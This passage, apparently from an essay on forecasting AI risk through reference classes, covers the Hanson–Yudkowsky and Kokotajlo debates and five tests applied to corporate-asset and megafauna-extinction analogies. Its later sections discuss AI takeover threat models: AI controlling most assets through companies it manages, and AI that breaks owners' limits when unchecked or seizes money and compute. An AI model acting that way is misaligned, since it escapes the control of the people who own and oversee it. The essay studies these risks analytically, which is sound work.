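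Hanson replied in the comments that he had discussed Yudkowsky's arguments for years and had never tried to end the conversation. He thought that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is whether the concepts behind a forecast have a good record. He wanted Yudkowsky to examine how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had served earlier forecasters. This is a fair demand, because a causal theory of a system nobody has built can also be chosen to suit its author. Yudkowsky suggested removing the labels and listing only the events a forecast relies on. He thought that the invention of farming, described this way, would tell us little about self-improving AI.

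### Dropping the term

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, recommends that people stop using the phrase "outside view". Two years earlier, he had read the research on forecasting and urged people to use the outside view far more. He had since heard them apply the term to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for bias, and feeling that a prediction sounds like science fiction. His lists of things people called outside views and things they called inside views both included Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

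Kokotajlo worries that people trust the other methods because of evidence that supports a different one. Kahneman and others found evidence that the records of similar projects improve forecasts. That evidence does not show that we should dismiss a prediction because it sounds strange, or double a timeline because things usually take longer than expected. Kokotajlo wants people to say which method they are using. He would call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy, and keep "reference class" for larger sets of more similar cases. By that standard, most of the classes in Freitas-Groff's study are analogies.

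One reviewer of the post agreed that the term covers too much but thought a permanent ban went too far, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism". The reviewer would rather ask people what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader still found the distinction useful, because some arguments rely on patterns in past events and others rely on mechanisms. Asking which method someone is using seems enough, as long as people do ask.

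### What survives the criticism

Freitas-Groff agrees that reference classes should start a discussion, not end it. He also argues that some classes fit better than others, even when none fits perfectly. We can learn almost nothing about superhuman AI from rates of meat recall, and hardly anyone would defend them as a reference class as strongly as the record of new species. The spread of estimates also shows which class a forecaster must rely on to get a high or low number.

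The last reply is the best, though it concedes much of Yudkowsky's point. The gap between 1 in 15 and 1 in 18,500 comes mainly from whether we treat AI as a newcomer that pursues its own aims or as one more hazard, like an asteroid. Freitas-Groff thinks the hazard figures are probably too low, because killing everyone is harder by accident than on purpose. That is an argument about how extinction would happen, so the reference classes help locate the disagreement, but people have to study AI systems to settle it.

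Outcomes within a reference class can also depend on the mechanism. Freitas-Groff reports that 62% to 80% of large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. He sees a parallel with a fast AI takeoff, which would leave people less time to adapt. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a few landmasses that also differed in other ways.

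### Five tests for a comparison

These disputes suggest five tests for anyone who compares AI with a human group:

1. **Name what is counted.** Staff, assets, revenue and extinct species can give very different answers.
2. **Fix the date of the human side.** People and firms change, partly by using AI.
3. **Say whether AI shares the mechanism or only the size.** Only a shared mechanism supports a prediction.
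4. **Try a second class.** If the answer changes greatly, report both answers.
5. **State what would count against the comparison.** This has to happen in advance, or any outcome can seem to confirm it.

One argument is that corporations hold more than half of the world's assets, so AI could come to control a similar share. That share measures legal ownership, and AI systems generally own nothing, so the argument should refer to assets whose use AI decides. The figure is from roughly 2021, when McKinsey published it, and corporations took centuries to reach it. Because corporations already hold these assets, AI could gain control of them quickly by managing existing companies, without acquiring anything.

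People might let AI manage their assets for the same reason they give money to companies, which is that they expect a return. But shareholders can replace the directors of a company that spends money badly, and it is less clear who could replace an AI that ran most companies. Governments are a good second reference class because they own only 9.4% of assets yet make the rules for nearly everyone, which shows that ownership is a poor measure of control. The comparison with companies would be weaker if AI became much better at managing money while owners still insisted on approving each large decision. It is a reasonable guide to how much people might delegate, but it gives no reason to expect any particular percentage.

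One argument is that AI has a 50% chance of wiping out humanity because humans wiped out half of all large animal species. That percentage depends on what we count, since 67% of genera disappeared, while one projection for all mammal species over the next century is 16%. The humans who wiped out the large species were hunter-gatherers with stone tools. Humans today could exterminate far more species, but they also protect some in nature reserves. We also have to specify when humanity would face the risk from AI, because people with capable AI of their own would be harder to wipe out than people without it.

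Freitas-Groff argues that the mechanism is shared at a general level, because disease, predation and over-harvesting are all ways a species expands without regard to its neighbours, and AI might do the same. But mammoths didn't design humans and couldn't inspect them or switch them off. A second class, mammals introduced to islands by people, gives a much lower figure. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and introduced herbivores had no measurable effect.

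The claim of a 50% chance therefore fails the fourth test badly, but the weaker claim that a more capable newcomer can be deadly without meaning any harm does not depend on the number. That claim and the comparison with early humans would be weaker if AI systems with large budgets kept to their owners' limits even when nobody was checking and breaking those limits would have helped them finish a task, and stronger if the systems often took money or computing power that nobody had given them.
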